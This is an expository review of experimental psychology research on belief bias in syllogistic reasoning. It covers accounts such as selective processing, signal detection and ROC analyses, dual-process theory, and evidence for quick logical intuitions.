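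Quayle and Ball call this strong support, but the difference is less than a quarter of a point on a six-point scale. It was significant on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction, but would not have been significant on the usual two-tailed test. Even if people do feel less sure about invalid arguments, that may not be why they rely on belief.

The same researchers reported three more experiments in *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2000). People were again more confident about valid arguments, this time with neutral conclusions only. Rearranging the premises to increase the load on working memory did not have the predicted effect on belief bias. The last experiment measured working memory directly, and the pattern of belief bias differed as predicted between people with high and low spatial recall.

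### Selective processing

The most recent of the five accounts comes from work by Evans and by Klauer, Musch and Naumer around 2000. In this account, people start from the conclusion and initially lean towards accepting it if it is believable and rejecting it if it is not. If they go on to reason, they usually try to build only one model, and belief determines which kind they look for.

A reader who sees the believable conclusion "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" looks for a case where the premises and the conclusion are all true, finds one easily, and accepts the argument. A reader who sees the unbelievable conclusion "Some cigarettes are not addictive" looks for a case where the premises are true and the conclusion is false, finds one just as easily, and rejects the argument. Indeterminately invalid arguments allow both kinds of case, so people can find whichever they look for.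 Valid arguments don't allow the second kind, so a reader who looks for one will fail, and belief has less effect. It still has some effect because of the reader's initial leaning.

In this account, people actively look for support for a believable conclusion, whereas in the older mental models account they stop at the first model if it happens to fit. The difference matters for invalid arguments whose conclusions are false in the first model that comes to mind. The mental models account implies that people will reject these arguments whether or not they believe the conclusion. But Evans and colleagues found in 2001 that people were reluctant to accept unbelievable conclusions even in syllogisms whose conclusions are rarely accepted, as an initial leaning against unbelievable conclusions would predict.

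### Timing how long people look at the premises

Acceptance rates record only people's final judgments, and several of these accounts can be made to fit them. Researchers therefore began to measure how long people spent on the premises. The mental models account predicts that people will go back to the premises to look for counterexamples when the conclusion is unbelievable, whereas the uncertainty account predicts that they will go back when the argument is invalid.

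An early eye-tracking study, Ball and Quayle's *The Effects of Belief and Logic in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1999), supported the uncertainty account. It obtained usable recordings from 17 of 20 students. The students looked at the premises for longer after seeing the conclusion than before on invalid problems, but not on valid ones. Whether the conclusion was believable made no significant difference.

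Ball, Phillips and colleagues (2006) later reached a different conclusion in *Effects of belief and logic on syllogistic reasoning*. They compared three accounts that all involve mental models by measuring how long people looked at the premises. They concluded that the results supported selective processing over both Oakhill and Johnson-Laird's mental models account and the uncertainty account. In their view, belief influences which model people build in the first place. People also spent longer on arguments with believable conclusions, the opposite of what would be expected if unbelievable conclusions triggered a search for counterexamples.

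However, Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief–logic conflict resolution in syllogistic reasoning*, pointed out a flaw in the 2006 study, which Ball had led. Valid conclusions always came after premises in the order "Some A are B; no B are C", and invalid ones after "No A are B; some B are C", so the order of the premises could have caused the differences in looking time. The 1999 study had the same flaw.

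Stupple and Ball used both orders for valid and invalid arguments. Their 48 students had to move a mouse to reveal each argument's three statements one at a time. The students spent longer on the premises of invalid arguments, as the uncertainty account predicts. Believability made no overall difference to the time spent on premises, which counts against selective scrutiny, although Stupple and Ball warn that the experiment may have been too small to detect one. The students also spent longer on the premises when validity and believability conflicted, which none of the five accounts had specifically predicted. Stupple and Ball thought this result best fitted a model by the psychologist Steven Sloman, in which people process logic and belief at the same time and then have to resolve any conflict.

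They also varied how the categories were arranged in the premises, to make half of the problems harder. Acceptance rates for believable and unbelievable conclusions differed by the following amounts.

| | Valid arguments | Invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Easier arrangement | 4 points | 35 points |
| Harder arrangement | 28 points | 36 points |

The interaction was large for the easier arrangement and nearly absent for the harder one, where belief affected valid arguments almost as much as invalid ones. This fits the idea that people rely on belief when reasoning becomes difficult, but not selective scrutiny, which predicts that harder problems should produce more random errors but no more belief bias. However, all the accounts that Stupple and Ball compared predicted that validity would have less influence in the harder arrangement, and there was no sign of that.

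In *When logic and belief collide*, Stupple, Ball and colleagues (2011) later tested selective processing using response times and differences between individuals, and found some support for it. Selective scrutiny has predicted the results least well, but no account has predicted all of them.

### The assumption behind the accounts

In the pooled 1983 figures, people accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 18 percentage points when the conclusions were believable and by 46 points when they were unbelievable. According to all five accounts, the gap is larger for unbelievable conclusions because people are better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones in that case. The proposed reasons are that people check these arguments more carefully, look for counterexamples, or fall back on a belief that happens to give the right answer.

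Trippas and colleagues note that almost every theory of belief bias assumes that belief changes people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Guyote and Sternberg's transitive-chain theory also assumes this but, unusually, predicts that people will do worse with unbelievable conclusions. Belief might instead make people more willing to say "valid" without changing that ability, and researchers using signal detection theory have argued that a difference between percentages cannot rule this out.

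## Whether belief impairs reasoning or shifts the threshold for saying "valid"

Signal detection theory can separate how well people reason from how readily they say "valid", if its assumptions hold.

### Discriminability and thresholds

The theory assumes that each argument leaves a person with a feeling of how strong it is. Valid arguments feel stronger on average, but some invalid arguments feel stronger than some valid ones. A graph of how often each level of strength occurs would show two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for valid arguments further to the right. The person sets a threshold and says "valid" whenever an argument feels stronger than that.

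The hit rate is the percentage of valid arguments that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the percentage of invalid ones. A lower threshold raises both. Psychologists call a general readiness or reluctance to say "valid" response bias. They call the ability to tell valid from invalid arguments discriminability, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and measure it as the distance between the peaks of the two curves:

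d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread. It is 0 for 50 per cent, about 1 for 84 per cent and about −1 for 16 per cent. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of valid arguments has a threshold one standard deviation below the peak of the valid curve. If they also accept 50 per cent of invalid arguments, the threshold is at the peak of the invalid curve. The peaks are then one standard deviation apart, so d′ is 1. Someone who accepts valid and invalid arguments equally often has a d′ of 0.

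Now suppose that a person has a d′ of 1 for all arguments, but uses a lenient threshold for believable conclusions and a strict one for unbelievable conclusions. The theory predicts these acceptance rates, in per cent:

| | Valid | Invalid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold (believable) | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Strict threshold (unbelievable) | 58 | 21 | 37 |

The gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments is nine points larger for unbelievable conclusions, even though the person is equally good at telling valid from invalid arguments in both cases. The gap is smaller at the lenient threshold used for believable conclusions because the person already accepts nearly all the valid arguments, so lowering the threshold further adds few valid arguments and many invalid ones. This looks like the belief-by-logic interaction, and a researcher who compared the gaps would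 wrongly conclude that the person reasons better about unbelievable conclusions.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves and d′ stays the same. It rises steeply from the bottom left corner of the graph and flattens towards the top right. Both rows of the table lie on one such curve. A person with better discriminability would have a curve closer to the top left corner, where hits are common and false alarms rare. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would measure discriminability fairly only if the curve were a straight line rising at 45 degrees.

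### The 1983 results as d′

The acceptance rates in the second experiment by Evans and colleagues give a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions (from 86 and 66 per cent) and 1.43 for unbelievable ones (from 62 and 13 per cent). The other two experiments show the same pattern, with values of 0 and 1.30 in the first and 0.90 and 1.63 in the third. The interaction therefore remains when d′ replaces subtraction. Taken at face value, these results indicate that people reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions.

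Chance is one of several reasons not to take the figures at face value. Each percentage in the second experiment is based on 64 judgements, so the difference of 0.76 has a margin of error of about 0.7 either way.

Another problem is that the figures pool many people's answers, because researchers can't calculate d′ for someone who judged only one argument of each kind. Pooling can distort the result. In an example from Trippas and colleagues, two people both have a d′ of 1. The one with a strict threshold accepts 31 per cent of valid and 7 per cent of invalid arguments, and the one with a lenient threshold accepts 84 and 50 per cent. Their averages, 57 and 28 per cent, imply a d′ of only 0.76. If thresholds varied more from person to person for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, pooling would make people look worse at judging the believable ones. The thresholds would have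 to vary enormously to produce the whole difference found in 1983, but the variation could account for part of it.

The formula for d′ also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose the curve for valid arguments is 1.5 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones. A person whose ability never changed would then have a d′ of about 0.57 at the lenient threshold in the table above and 0.93 at the strict one. People use more lenient thresholds for believable conclusions, so this error would also exaggerate the advantage for unbelievable ones. Collecting more data reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce either of these distortions.

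### The dispute over the curve

In 2000, before anyone applied signal detection theory to belief bias, Klauer, Musch and Naumer criticised the usual comparison of percentages because changes from different starting percentages are hard to compare. They proposed a multinomial model in which a person either detects whether an argument is valid and answers correctly, or fails to detect this and guesses. Belief could affect the chance of detection, the guesses, or both.

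A simple version of the model shows how it differs from signal detection theory. Suppose a person detects the right answer 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the argument is valid. If they guess "valid" 80 per cent of the time when unsure, they will accept 86 per cent of valid arguments and 56 per cent of invalid ones. If they guess "valid" only 40 per cent of the time, they will accept 58 and 28 per cent, so the gap is still 30 points. On a plot of the two acceptance rates, a change in guessing therefore moves the person along a straight line, while a change in the gap would mean detection had changed. Klauer, Musch and Naumer concluded from a long series of experiments that belief affects both guessing and detection, and developed the selective processing account to explain this.

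Much therefore depends on whether the ROC is straight or curved. Dube, Rotello and Heit tested this in 2010 by asking people how confident they were in each answer, which let them calculate hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the rates for a very strict threshold, and adding progressively less confident answers gives the rates for more lenient ones. The resulting points formed a curve. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, with the believable ones further towards the lenient end. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief bias is purely a response bias and that theories of how belief changes reasoning had been trying to explain an effect that does not exist.

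*The Neural Correlates of Belief Bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) lists the acceptance rates from two of these experiments. In one, people accepted 86 per cent of valid and 61 per cent of invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, and 68 and 32 per cent when it was unbelievable. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was 25 points for believable conclusions and 36 for unbelievable ones, but d′ was similar, at about 0.80 and 0.94.

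The other experiment used abstract arguments, so people had no prior beliefs about the content. The researchers told one group that 85 per cent of the conclusions were valid and another that 15 per cent were, but both groups saw the same problems, half of them valid. The first group accepted 79 per cent of valid arguments and 67 per cent of invalid ones, and the second accepted 55 and 31 per cent. The gap between valid and invalid arguments was twice as large in the second group (24 points against 12), so an interaction can appear without any beliefs about the content. d′ also differed, at roughly 0.37 in the first group and 0.62 in the second. If the instructions changed only the thresholds, as the researchers intended, then d′ calculated from pooled percentages can be misleading too.

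Rotello and Heit point out that anyone who accepts believable conclusions more often than unbelievable ones must do worse on conflict problems, provided that the experiment has equal numbers of each kind. This follows from arithmetic, whether the cause is a shifted threshold or poor reasoning. The lower accuracy on conflict problems that Robison and Unsworth found is therefore another measure of belief bias and cannot be used to identify its cause. Some neuroscientists have nevertheless treated lower accuracy on these problems as a sign of a struggle between logic and belief.

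Klauer and Kellen (2011) argued in reply to Dube and colleagues that a detection model does not have to predict a straight line when people give confidence ratings, because people who have detected the answer can still use the rating scale in different ways. Their revised model fitted the data better than the signal detection model did, and it implied that belief affected both reasoning and response bias. Dube and colleagues answered with simulations suggesting that the revised model fitted better only because it was flexible enough to fit almost any pattern (recounted in Trippas, Handley and Verde, 2014, *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*). After the exchange, both models still described the data tolerably, but only the revised model implied that belief affects reasoning.

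### The meta-analysis of 2018

Trippas and colleagues tried to settle the matter by collecting the individual answers from 22 data sets, some unpublished, in which a total of 993 participants had rated their confidence. They analysed the answers with a hierarchical model rather than pooling them. Such a model estimates separate values for each person, study and form of syllogism, on the assumption that people, studies and forms resemble one another to some extent.

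Estimated discriminability was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, using a version of d′ that does not require the curves to be equally wide. The plausible values ranged from 0.46 to 0.78 for believable conclusions and from 0.52 to 0.83 for unbelievable ones, so the ranges largely overlap. Under the model, the data made a difference of practically zero about seven times more probable than before. A small difference remains possible, but not one as large as in the 1983 figures.

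The curves for valid and invalid arguments were also about equally wide. When Trippas and colleagues deliberately pooled the answers within each study, as earlier researchers had, the valid curve for unbelievable conclusions appeared 21 per cent wider than the invalid one, and estimated discriminability fell to about 0.46. The evidence that simple d′ was unsuitable had therefore come largely from pooling. Researchers can reanalyse the plain "valid" or "invalid" answers from older studies without rerunning the experiments, as long as they allow for differences between people and between syllogisms.

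Trippas and colleagues checked this without confidence ratings in a new online experiment, for which they aimed to recruit 125 people. On some problems, participants had to pick the one valid argument from two, three or four, and on others they had to pick the one invalid argument. If the curves are equally wide, people should do equally well at both tasks. Their accuracy was similar, at 64 and 60 per cent with two arguments, 43 per cent on both tasks with three, and 38 and 34 per cent with four.

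The average result for all 993 people may hide differences between them. In the largest study, 182 participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short problems with tempting wrong answers. One asks how many days 5 workers need to make 5 widgets if 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days. The tempting answer is 5, but each worker takes 100 days to make a widget, so the right answer is 100. The researchers compared people who got at least one problem right with those who got none right:

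| | d′, believable | d′, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right (111 people) | 0.91 | 1.38 |
| None right (71 people) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

The more reflective group reasoned better about unbelievable conclusions than about believable ones, as most theories of belief bias predict. Trippas and colleagues suggest that reflective people look for counterexamples when they doubt a conclusion, while others find unbelievable material harder to think about, and that the two effects cancel out on average. The table only partly supports this explanation, because the less reflective group shows hardly any difference, and people in the study as a whole did better with unbelievable conclusions. A more cautious reading is that belief affects the reasoning of some people and mainly shifts the threshold of others for saying "valid".

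The 2014 experiment by Trippas, Handley and Verde fits that reading, but it is not independent evidence because the meta-analysis seems to include its 76 students. Each student judged 64 syllogisms, and half of the students read them in a faint, ornate font. Discriminability was 0.57 for believable conclusions and 0.76 for unbelievable ones, a statistically significant difference. Among students who read the ordinary font, those who scored higher on a test of abstract reasoning had values of 1.00 and 1.48, while those who scored lower had 0.56 and 0.60. Across both fonts, belief moved the lower scorers' thresholds by about 1.06 standard deviations and the higher scorers' by 0.42. The higher scorers were less biased in their willingness to say "valid", but a larger share of their bias came from how they reasoned.

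*Motivated Reasoning and Response Bias* (Trippas, 2013), the thesis from which much of this work grew, includes some experiments in which people chose which of two arguments was valid. This avoided the threshold problem because a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help with that choice. Belief made no difference when both arguments were in full view, but when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they did better with unbelievable conclusions. Trippas also concluded that a person's thinking style explained the influence of ability, which suggests that it matters whether people stop to reflect, not just how capable they are.

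The evidence on both sides has limits. Nearly all the studies in the meta-analysis used the same 16 forms of syllogism. Their participants also each judged more arguments than participants in the studies by Klauer, Musch and Naumer, who sometimes gave each person as few as eight. Trippas and colleagues suspect that people given a long series of problems may approach them differently, which could explain why the two groups of researchers reached different conclusions.

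### A lower threshold or a stronger feeling

Even if belief leaves discriminability alone, it might make every argument for a believable conclusion feel stronger, whether valid or not, instead of moving the threshold. On the graph, both bell curves would move to the right while the threshold stayed where it was. In the standard model, this produces the same answers as moving the threshold the same distance to the left, because only the threshold's position relative to the curves matters. The psychological difference is whether people find the argument more convincing or just accept it despite knowing how weak it is.

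Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by showing some people only believable conclusions and others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief changes how strong arguments feel, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, so both groups should accept the same percentages. If belief changes how much strength people demand before calling an argument valid, the groups should accept different percentages.

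The earlier conference version, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, gives the results. The arguments used invented words such as "krabbers" to keep the premises neutral. In the first experiment 38 students saw both kinds of conclusion, and in the second 40 saw only believable ones and 39 only unbelievable ones. They accepted these percentages:

| | Valid | Invalid |
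|---|---|---|
| Both kinds seen: believable | 83 | 56 |
| Both kinds seen: unbelievable | 71 | 37 |
| Only believable seen | 82 | 58 |
| Only unbelievable seen | 75 | 34 |

The bias was about as large when people could not compare believable and unbelievable conclusions, which favours a shifted threshold. Stephens and colleagues analysed the answers with a two-step model in which a person first decides whether the argument is valid, then rates their confidence from an imperfect memory of how strong it felt. In both experiments, they found a clear shift in the threshold and no difference in how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments.

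The argument assumes that people adjust their thresholds to the arguments they are given, but they might not. All the students had practised on four abstract problems beforehand, and could have kept the same standard for the main task. In that case, the believable group would still have accepted more arguments if theirs merely felt stronger. The finding about discriminability also depends on the model. In the second experiment, d′ calculated directly from the percentages is 0.71 for the believable group and 1.09 for the unbelievable one. The curves that Stephens and colleagues fitted also combine the answers of everyone in a group. Their conclusion in 2019, that belief bias "primarily reflects changes in response bias", allows for a smaller effect on reasoning.

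### Everyday political arguments

Researchers can also apply signal detection theory to arguments that are good or bad in a looser sense than valid or invalid. In *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*, a 2023 conference paper, Deans-Browne and Singmann asked people how far they agreed with political claims such as "abortion should be legal" and then to rate arguments for those claims. The good arguments explained why the claim was true, while the bad ones gave no explanation and committed a fallacy, such as relying on an authority.

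People rated the good arguments higher, and they also gave higher ratings to arguments for claims they agreed with. A linear model, which treats each step on the rating scale as equal, showed no effect of belief on their ability to tell good arguments from bad. But when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories and used a signal detection analysis, they found that people discriminated better the more strongly they held the belief. Most theories of belief bias predict the opposite. This finding may be due more to the statistical method than to how people reason, and people were judging the quality of arguments, which can legitimately depend on background knowledge. Still, the result suggests that any advantage for unbelievable conclusions may not extend beyond syllogisms.

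### Why a shifted threshold is still an error

Response bias, a shift in the threshold for saying "valid", is sometimes sensible. If a person learns that 85 per cent of the arguments in a set are valid but cannot tell for certain which ones, they will make fewer mistakes by calling the doubtful ones valid. Stephens and colleagues compare belief bias to asking for stronger evidence that an unusual event has happened, which is also sensible.

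But the participants in these experiments had to judge whether the conclusion followed, not whether it was true. The experimenters also made half of the arguments with believable conclusions valid, and half of those with unbelievable conclusions. Believability therefore gave no clue to the right answer, and participants had nothing to gain from using a different threshold for each kind of conclusion.

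With a single threshold midway between the two curves, the person with a d′ of 1 would judge 69 per cent of all arguments correctly. With the lenient and strict thresholds in the first table, they judge 66 per cent correctly. The overall loss is small because the shift helps on some problems and hurts on others. They are right about 84 per cent of the time when validity and believability agree, but only 48 per cent of the time on conflict problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. Someone can therefore accept most of the invalid arguments for conclusions they already believe, even though their ability to distinguish valid from invalid arguments is unchanged.

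## Fast and slow thinking, and the evidence for quick logical intuitions

Signal detection theory describes the answers people give but not how they arrive at them. Someone judging the argument about roses might recognize at once that roses are flowers and answer before reading the premises properly, or they might work through the premises and turn to their beliefs only when they lose track. Psychologists long assumed that beliefs influence people before logic does, because logical reasoning is slower and takes effort. Over the past fifteen years, several groups have reported that people respond to the validity of simple arguments almost immediately. Others have repeated some of those experiments with tighter controls and concluded that people are responding to something other than validity.

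### A default answer and an override

Dual-process theory is the view that reasoning combines fast, effortless processes with slow ones that need a lot of working memory. Evans and Stanovich (2013) call these Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Type 1 processes are autonomous, meaning they run whether or not the person intends them to. Type 2 processes support hypothetical thinking, such as supposing that all mammals walk in order to see what would follow.

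Evans and Stanovich prefer a default-interventionist theory, in which Type 1 processes produce a default answer that people give unless Type 2 processes intervene. According to this theory, someone who reads the roses argument immediately feels that the conclusion is right. To reject the argument, they have to put that feeling aside and check the premises. If they lack the time, memory or inclination, they answer "valid". Selective processing, one of the accounts of the belief-by-logic interaction, is a theory of this kind.

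The theory implies that people cannot respond to an argument's validity without effort. Most of the recent experiments test this claim, which is stronger than the claim that careful reasoning takes effort, which almost no one disputes.

### Time pressure, memory load and ability

If people need time to override a default answer, hurrying them should increase belief bias. In 2005, Evans and Curtis-Holmes compared answers to syllogisms given under ordinary conditions with answers given under a 10-second limit. The time limit led to substantially more belief bias and substantially fewer logically correct answers. Stupple and Ball explain that selective processing predicts this result because a person in a hurry is more likely to stay with the default.

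In *Dual Processing in Reasoning* (2006), De Neys had people judge syllogisms while doing a second task that used up working memory. The load made them less accurate on problems where belief conflicted with logic, but not on those where belief pointed to the correct answer, as one would expect if people under load fall back on belief.

People with more working memory capacity did better on the conflict problems, but the load affected them about as much as it did everyone else. Their better performance apparently depended on working memory.

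The difference between the two kinds of problem matters because load could simply have made people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The person in the earlier example, with a d′ of 1 and a different threshold for each kind of conclusion, is right about 84 per cent of the time when logic and belief agree and 48 per cent when they conflict. If load halved d′ and left the thresholds alone, accuracy would fall on both kinds of problem, to about 78 and 39 per cent. A drop on conflict problems alone suggests that people also relied more on belief, although a small drop on the easier, no-conflict problems would be hard to detect.

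Evidence about ability fits the older theory too. Thompson and colleagues (2018) call the link between cognitive capacity and reasoning performance a critical pillar of dual-process theories. They cite a 2010 experiment by Evans, Handley, Neilens and Over in which instructions to reason logically improved accuracy, but only among people with high capacity. Individual differences in response times also fit the theory. Stupple and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how logical their answers were. The least biased group took longer to answer than the most biased group, especially on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where people most need to resist the temptation to answer "yes".

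The evidence on whether more time reduces belief bias is mixed. Shubert, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) cite a 2009 study by Evans, Handley and Bacon in which showing people problems for less time did not increase belief bias. They also cite 2017 work by Newman, Gibb and Thompson, which suggests that extra time can make people more likely to draw conclusions that match their beliefs.

One reason may be that people can't always consult their beliefs quickly. Most people know immediately that steel hammers are hard, but they may have to think about whether some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, one of the "unbelievable" conclusions in the 1983 study. A reader with more time can also think of more reasons why a conclusion is true, and those reasons may have nothing to do with the premises.

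### Slowing down when logic and belief disagree

Inspection times provided some of the first evidence against the idea that people simply consult their beliefs first and use logic afterwards. The students in Stupple and Ball's study spent longer looking at the premises when validity and believability conflicted. A conflict can slow people down only if they have some information about both before they answer.

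The effect was clearer for valid arguments. Students spent significantly longer on the premises when a valid conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable (p = .027). For invalid arguments, they spent longer when the conclusion was believable, but that difference was not statistically significant by itself (p = .12). The pattern did not appear in the time they spent on the conclusions.

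Stupple and Ball favoured Sloman's model, in which the two processes run simultaneously, but they note that it must also assume that people wait for both to finish before answering. Otherwise the faster, belief-based process would nearly always determine the answer, and people would show only bias. The assumption is awkward because a fast process offers little advantage if every decision has to wait for the slow one.

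De Neys proposed a way around this in 2012. If some logical processing is also fast, people can notice a conflict without waiting for slow reasoning. A logical intuition is a fast, effortless sensitivity to whether an argument is valid. Defenders of the idea don't claim that people can sense the validity of every argument. One explanation they offer is that people use simple patterns of inference so often that these become automatic, as reading does.

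Much of the evidence for this idea comes from people who get conflict problems wrong. In *Eye movements, pupil dilation, and conflict detection in reasoning*, Purcell, Roberts and colleagues review earlier work and report that people take longer and feel less confident on conflict problems even when they give the answer that matches their beliefs. A student who accepts the roses argument may therefore have some sense that the answer is wrong.

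These measurements do not show when the logical answer came to mind. The participants had been told to judge validity, so some could have reasoned slowly, reached the right answer, doubted it and gone with their beliefs. That would also have made them slower and less confident, even if they had no logical intuition. Purcell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. To avoid it, researchers needed methods that either prevented slow reasoning or gave people no reason to attempt it.

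### First and second answers to the same problem

In the two-response method, people answer each problem twice. They first give whatever answer comes to mind, under a short deadline and often while holding something else in memory. They then see the problem again and answer with no time limit. If the default-interventionist theory is right, people who finish with the correct answer to a conflict problem should usually have started with the wrong one.

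Bago and De Neys used this method in four experiments published in 2017. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that slow thinking rarely corrected a wrong first answer, and that people more often had the logical answer from the start. Bago and De Neys also found that people gave these correct first answers quickly and with high confidence.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that correct answers normally depend on overriding a first intuition. But guessing between two possible answers is right half the time, so some correct first answers must be luck. People's high confidence in their correct first answers makes it unlikely that all of them were. A deadline and a memory task also cannot rule out deliberate reasoning entirely, since the easiest arguments may need very little of it.

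In a recent study, Charbit, Boissin and colleagues used the same method to investigate when quick correct answers develop. They tested more than 300 French pupils, about half of them aged around 12 and the rest around 17 (Petrova, 2026, *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*). In one problem, a person picked at random from a group of 995 accountants and five clowns is funny. The stereotype suggests a clown, but the numbers make an accountant far more likely. The pupils had three seconds to give their first answer while remembering a grid of symbols.

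The older pupils gave more correct first answers than the younger ones, and only the older pupils improved when they had time to think. Among the 17-year-olds, those with higher scores on a test of cognitive ability were the most likely to correct a wrong first answer, but their scores had no strong link to getting the first answer right. In adults, higher ability does tend to go with correct first answers. The researchers suggest that rules which at first take effort become automatic with years of practice, and training can also make correct answers come faster.

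These pupils' task was about probability, not whether an argument was valid, and they could answer correctly by choosing the larger group without understanding why that was right. The study supports the general idea that people can learn to give good answers quickly, but it doesn't show that adults have intuitions about validity.

### Judging belief or validity on cue

If validity affects people who are not trying to judge it, they probably aren't working it out on purpose. In 2011 Handley, Newstead and Trippas tested for this effect by asking people to judge the conclusion's validity on half of the problems and its believability on the other half. All the arguments were *modus ponens* (if P, then Q; P; therefore Q).

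People made more mistakes and took longer when judging believability if validity pointed to the opposite answer. According to the default-interventionist theory, validity should have little effect on these judgements, because people should answer from belief before they consider logic.

Trippas, Thompson and Handley (2016), in *When fast logic meets slow belief*, repeated the experiment and added a harder form, *modus tollens*: if P, then Q; not Q; therefore not P. One of their *modus ponens* arguments was:

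- If a child is happy, then it cries.
- Suppose a child is happy.
- Does it follow that the child cries?

The correct answer is "valid" if the question is about logic and "unbelievable" if it is about belief. Participants found out which was wanted from the answer options, which appeared together with the second premise and the conclusion. The researchers recruited 45 students and left out two who seemed to have misunderstood the task. Each student judged 64 arguments. The percentages of correct answers were:

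| | Belief judgements | Validity judgements |
|---|---|---|
| *Modus ponens*, no conflict | 93 | 97 |
| *Modus ponens*, conflict | 63 | 73 |
| *Modus tollens*, no conflict | 91 | 86 |
| *Modus tollens*, conflict | 67 | 69 |

On *modus ponens*, conflict reduced accuracy by 30 points for belief judgements and 24 for validity judgements. So validity interfered with belief judgements at least as much as belief interfered with validity judgements. Trippas, Thompson and Handley took this as evidence that people process both at once, and that whichever is simpler to work out interferes more with the other. They expected the asymmetry to shrink or reverse for *modus tollens*, which is harder, and reported that it disappeared.

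In the raw figures, the difference remained for *modus tollens*. Conflict lowered performance by 24 points on belief judgements and 17 on validity judgements, a difference of seven points, compared with six for *modus ponens*. The difference was statistically significant only for *modus ponens*, and the direct test of whether the two forms differed narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

Accuracy without conflict was already close to 100%, so percentages also cause the same problem here as in the dispute over the belief-by-logic interaction. In odds calculated from the group averages for *modus ponens*, conflict divides the odds of a correct answer by about 8 for belief judgements and about 12 for validity judgements, so belief appears to interfere with validity judgements more than validity interferes with belief judgements. Response times showed no asymmetry on either argument form. The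 experiment gives good evidence that validity and belief each interfere with judgements of the other, but much weaker evidence about which interferes more.

The speed of the logical processing is also unclear. Students took about four and a half seconds to answer, which is long enough to reason through *modus ponens* deliberately. They didn't need to do this on the belief trials, but because they were switching unpredictably between the two tasks, they may have got into the habit of checking both logic and belief.

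The same worry applies more strongly to the experiment by Purcell and colleagues, who tracked the eyes of 38 students on a similar task. Students saw the conclusion for three seconds before the answer options showed them whether to judge validity or belief, so a sensible student would have used that time to prepare both answers. Once the options appeared, students took 1.16 seconds to answer conflict problems and 1.00 second to answer the others. They also looked back and forth between the conclusion and the options more often on conflict problems, 1.59 times on average compared with 1.20 on the others.

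Their pupils, which widen with mental effort, were also generally larger on conflict problems, though not reliably for every type of problem. Conflict had these effects even when students gave the answer that matched their beliefs. The physical measurements confirm that people register the conflict, but they cannot show that the logical answer came to mind without effort.

Thompson and colleagues addressed the speed problem by setting a deadline for answers, in samples of 112 and 224 people. When logic or statistics conflicted with belief, people with high cognitive capacity were better at judging the logic or statistics than the belief, even when they had to answer quickly. The traditional explanation is that such people are better at overriding their first answers, but these results suggest that their first answers may also be different.

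### Liking and brightness ratings

Morsanyi and Handley asked people how much they liked sentences, without mentioning logic. They reported in 2012 that people liked a sentence more if it followed logically from the sentences before it. Klauer and Singmann then found that the valid and invalid arguments in some of the materials differed in content, and that the effect disappeared when the content was balanced.

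In *Logic Brightens My Day*, Trippas, Handley and colleagues corrected this by assigning content to arguments at random for each participant. They showed 42 students three sentences, one after another, and asked how much they liked the last one, from 1 (dislike very much) to 6 (like very much). The first two sentences stayed on the screen for two seconds each. The students were told to go with their gut feelings and not to think about their reasons.

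They gave these average ratings:

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionals ("if ... then") | 4.09 | 2.82 |
| Disjunctions ("either ... or") | 4.16 | 2.69 |
| Syllogisms | 3.58 | 2.89 |

The students also liked believable statements more, and believability affected their liking about as much as validity did. Trippas and colleagues explained both effects by fluency, the ease with which people process something. A sentence that fits with what came before is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a quality of the sentence itself.

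A simpler explanation is that the students didn't know what it means to like a sentence such as "No wines are tools" and decided to like the ones that seemed correct. To rule this out, the researchers asked 48 other students to judge how bright the text was. Half the arguments appeared in one shade of grey and half in a slightly different one. On a scale from 1 to 6, the students rated valid conclusions 3.95 on average and invalid ones 3.68. The actual difference in shade had a larger effect (4.15 compared with 3.48).

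A third experiment, with 74 people from Plymouth, produced a similar result for validity (4.00 and 3.76). Each participant held a pen between the teeth, which makes the face smile, or between the lips, which prevents smiling. The smilers rated the text very slightly brighter. Trippas and colleagues concluded that validity, like a forced smile, produces a vague feeling that people mistake for something else. They argued that nobody has a good reason to use validity when judging the brightness of text, so people who did so must have been unaware of it.

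### Whether people are responding to validity

An experiment that compares valid arguments with invalid ones can show an effect of validity only if the two sets are otherwise alike. In *Are Logical Intuitions Only Make-Believe?*, Meyer-Grant, Cruz and colleagues found two other differences between the sets used in the liking and brightness experiments. A pair of syllogisms from those experiments illustrates both differences. Each syllogism has the premises that all wines are mips and no mips are tools. The valid conclusion is that no wines are tools, and the invalid one is that some wines are tools.

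Readers normally try to build a coherent picture of what they read, and they would fail here because the premises rule out the invalid conclusion. They might dislike the conclusion because it contradicts the premises, even if they have no general sense of whether conclusions follow from premises. To test for a response to validity itself, an experiment also needs invalid conclusions that the premises allow but do not guarantee, like the conclusion about roses.

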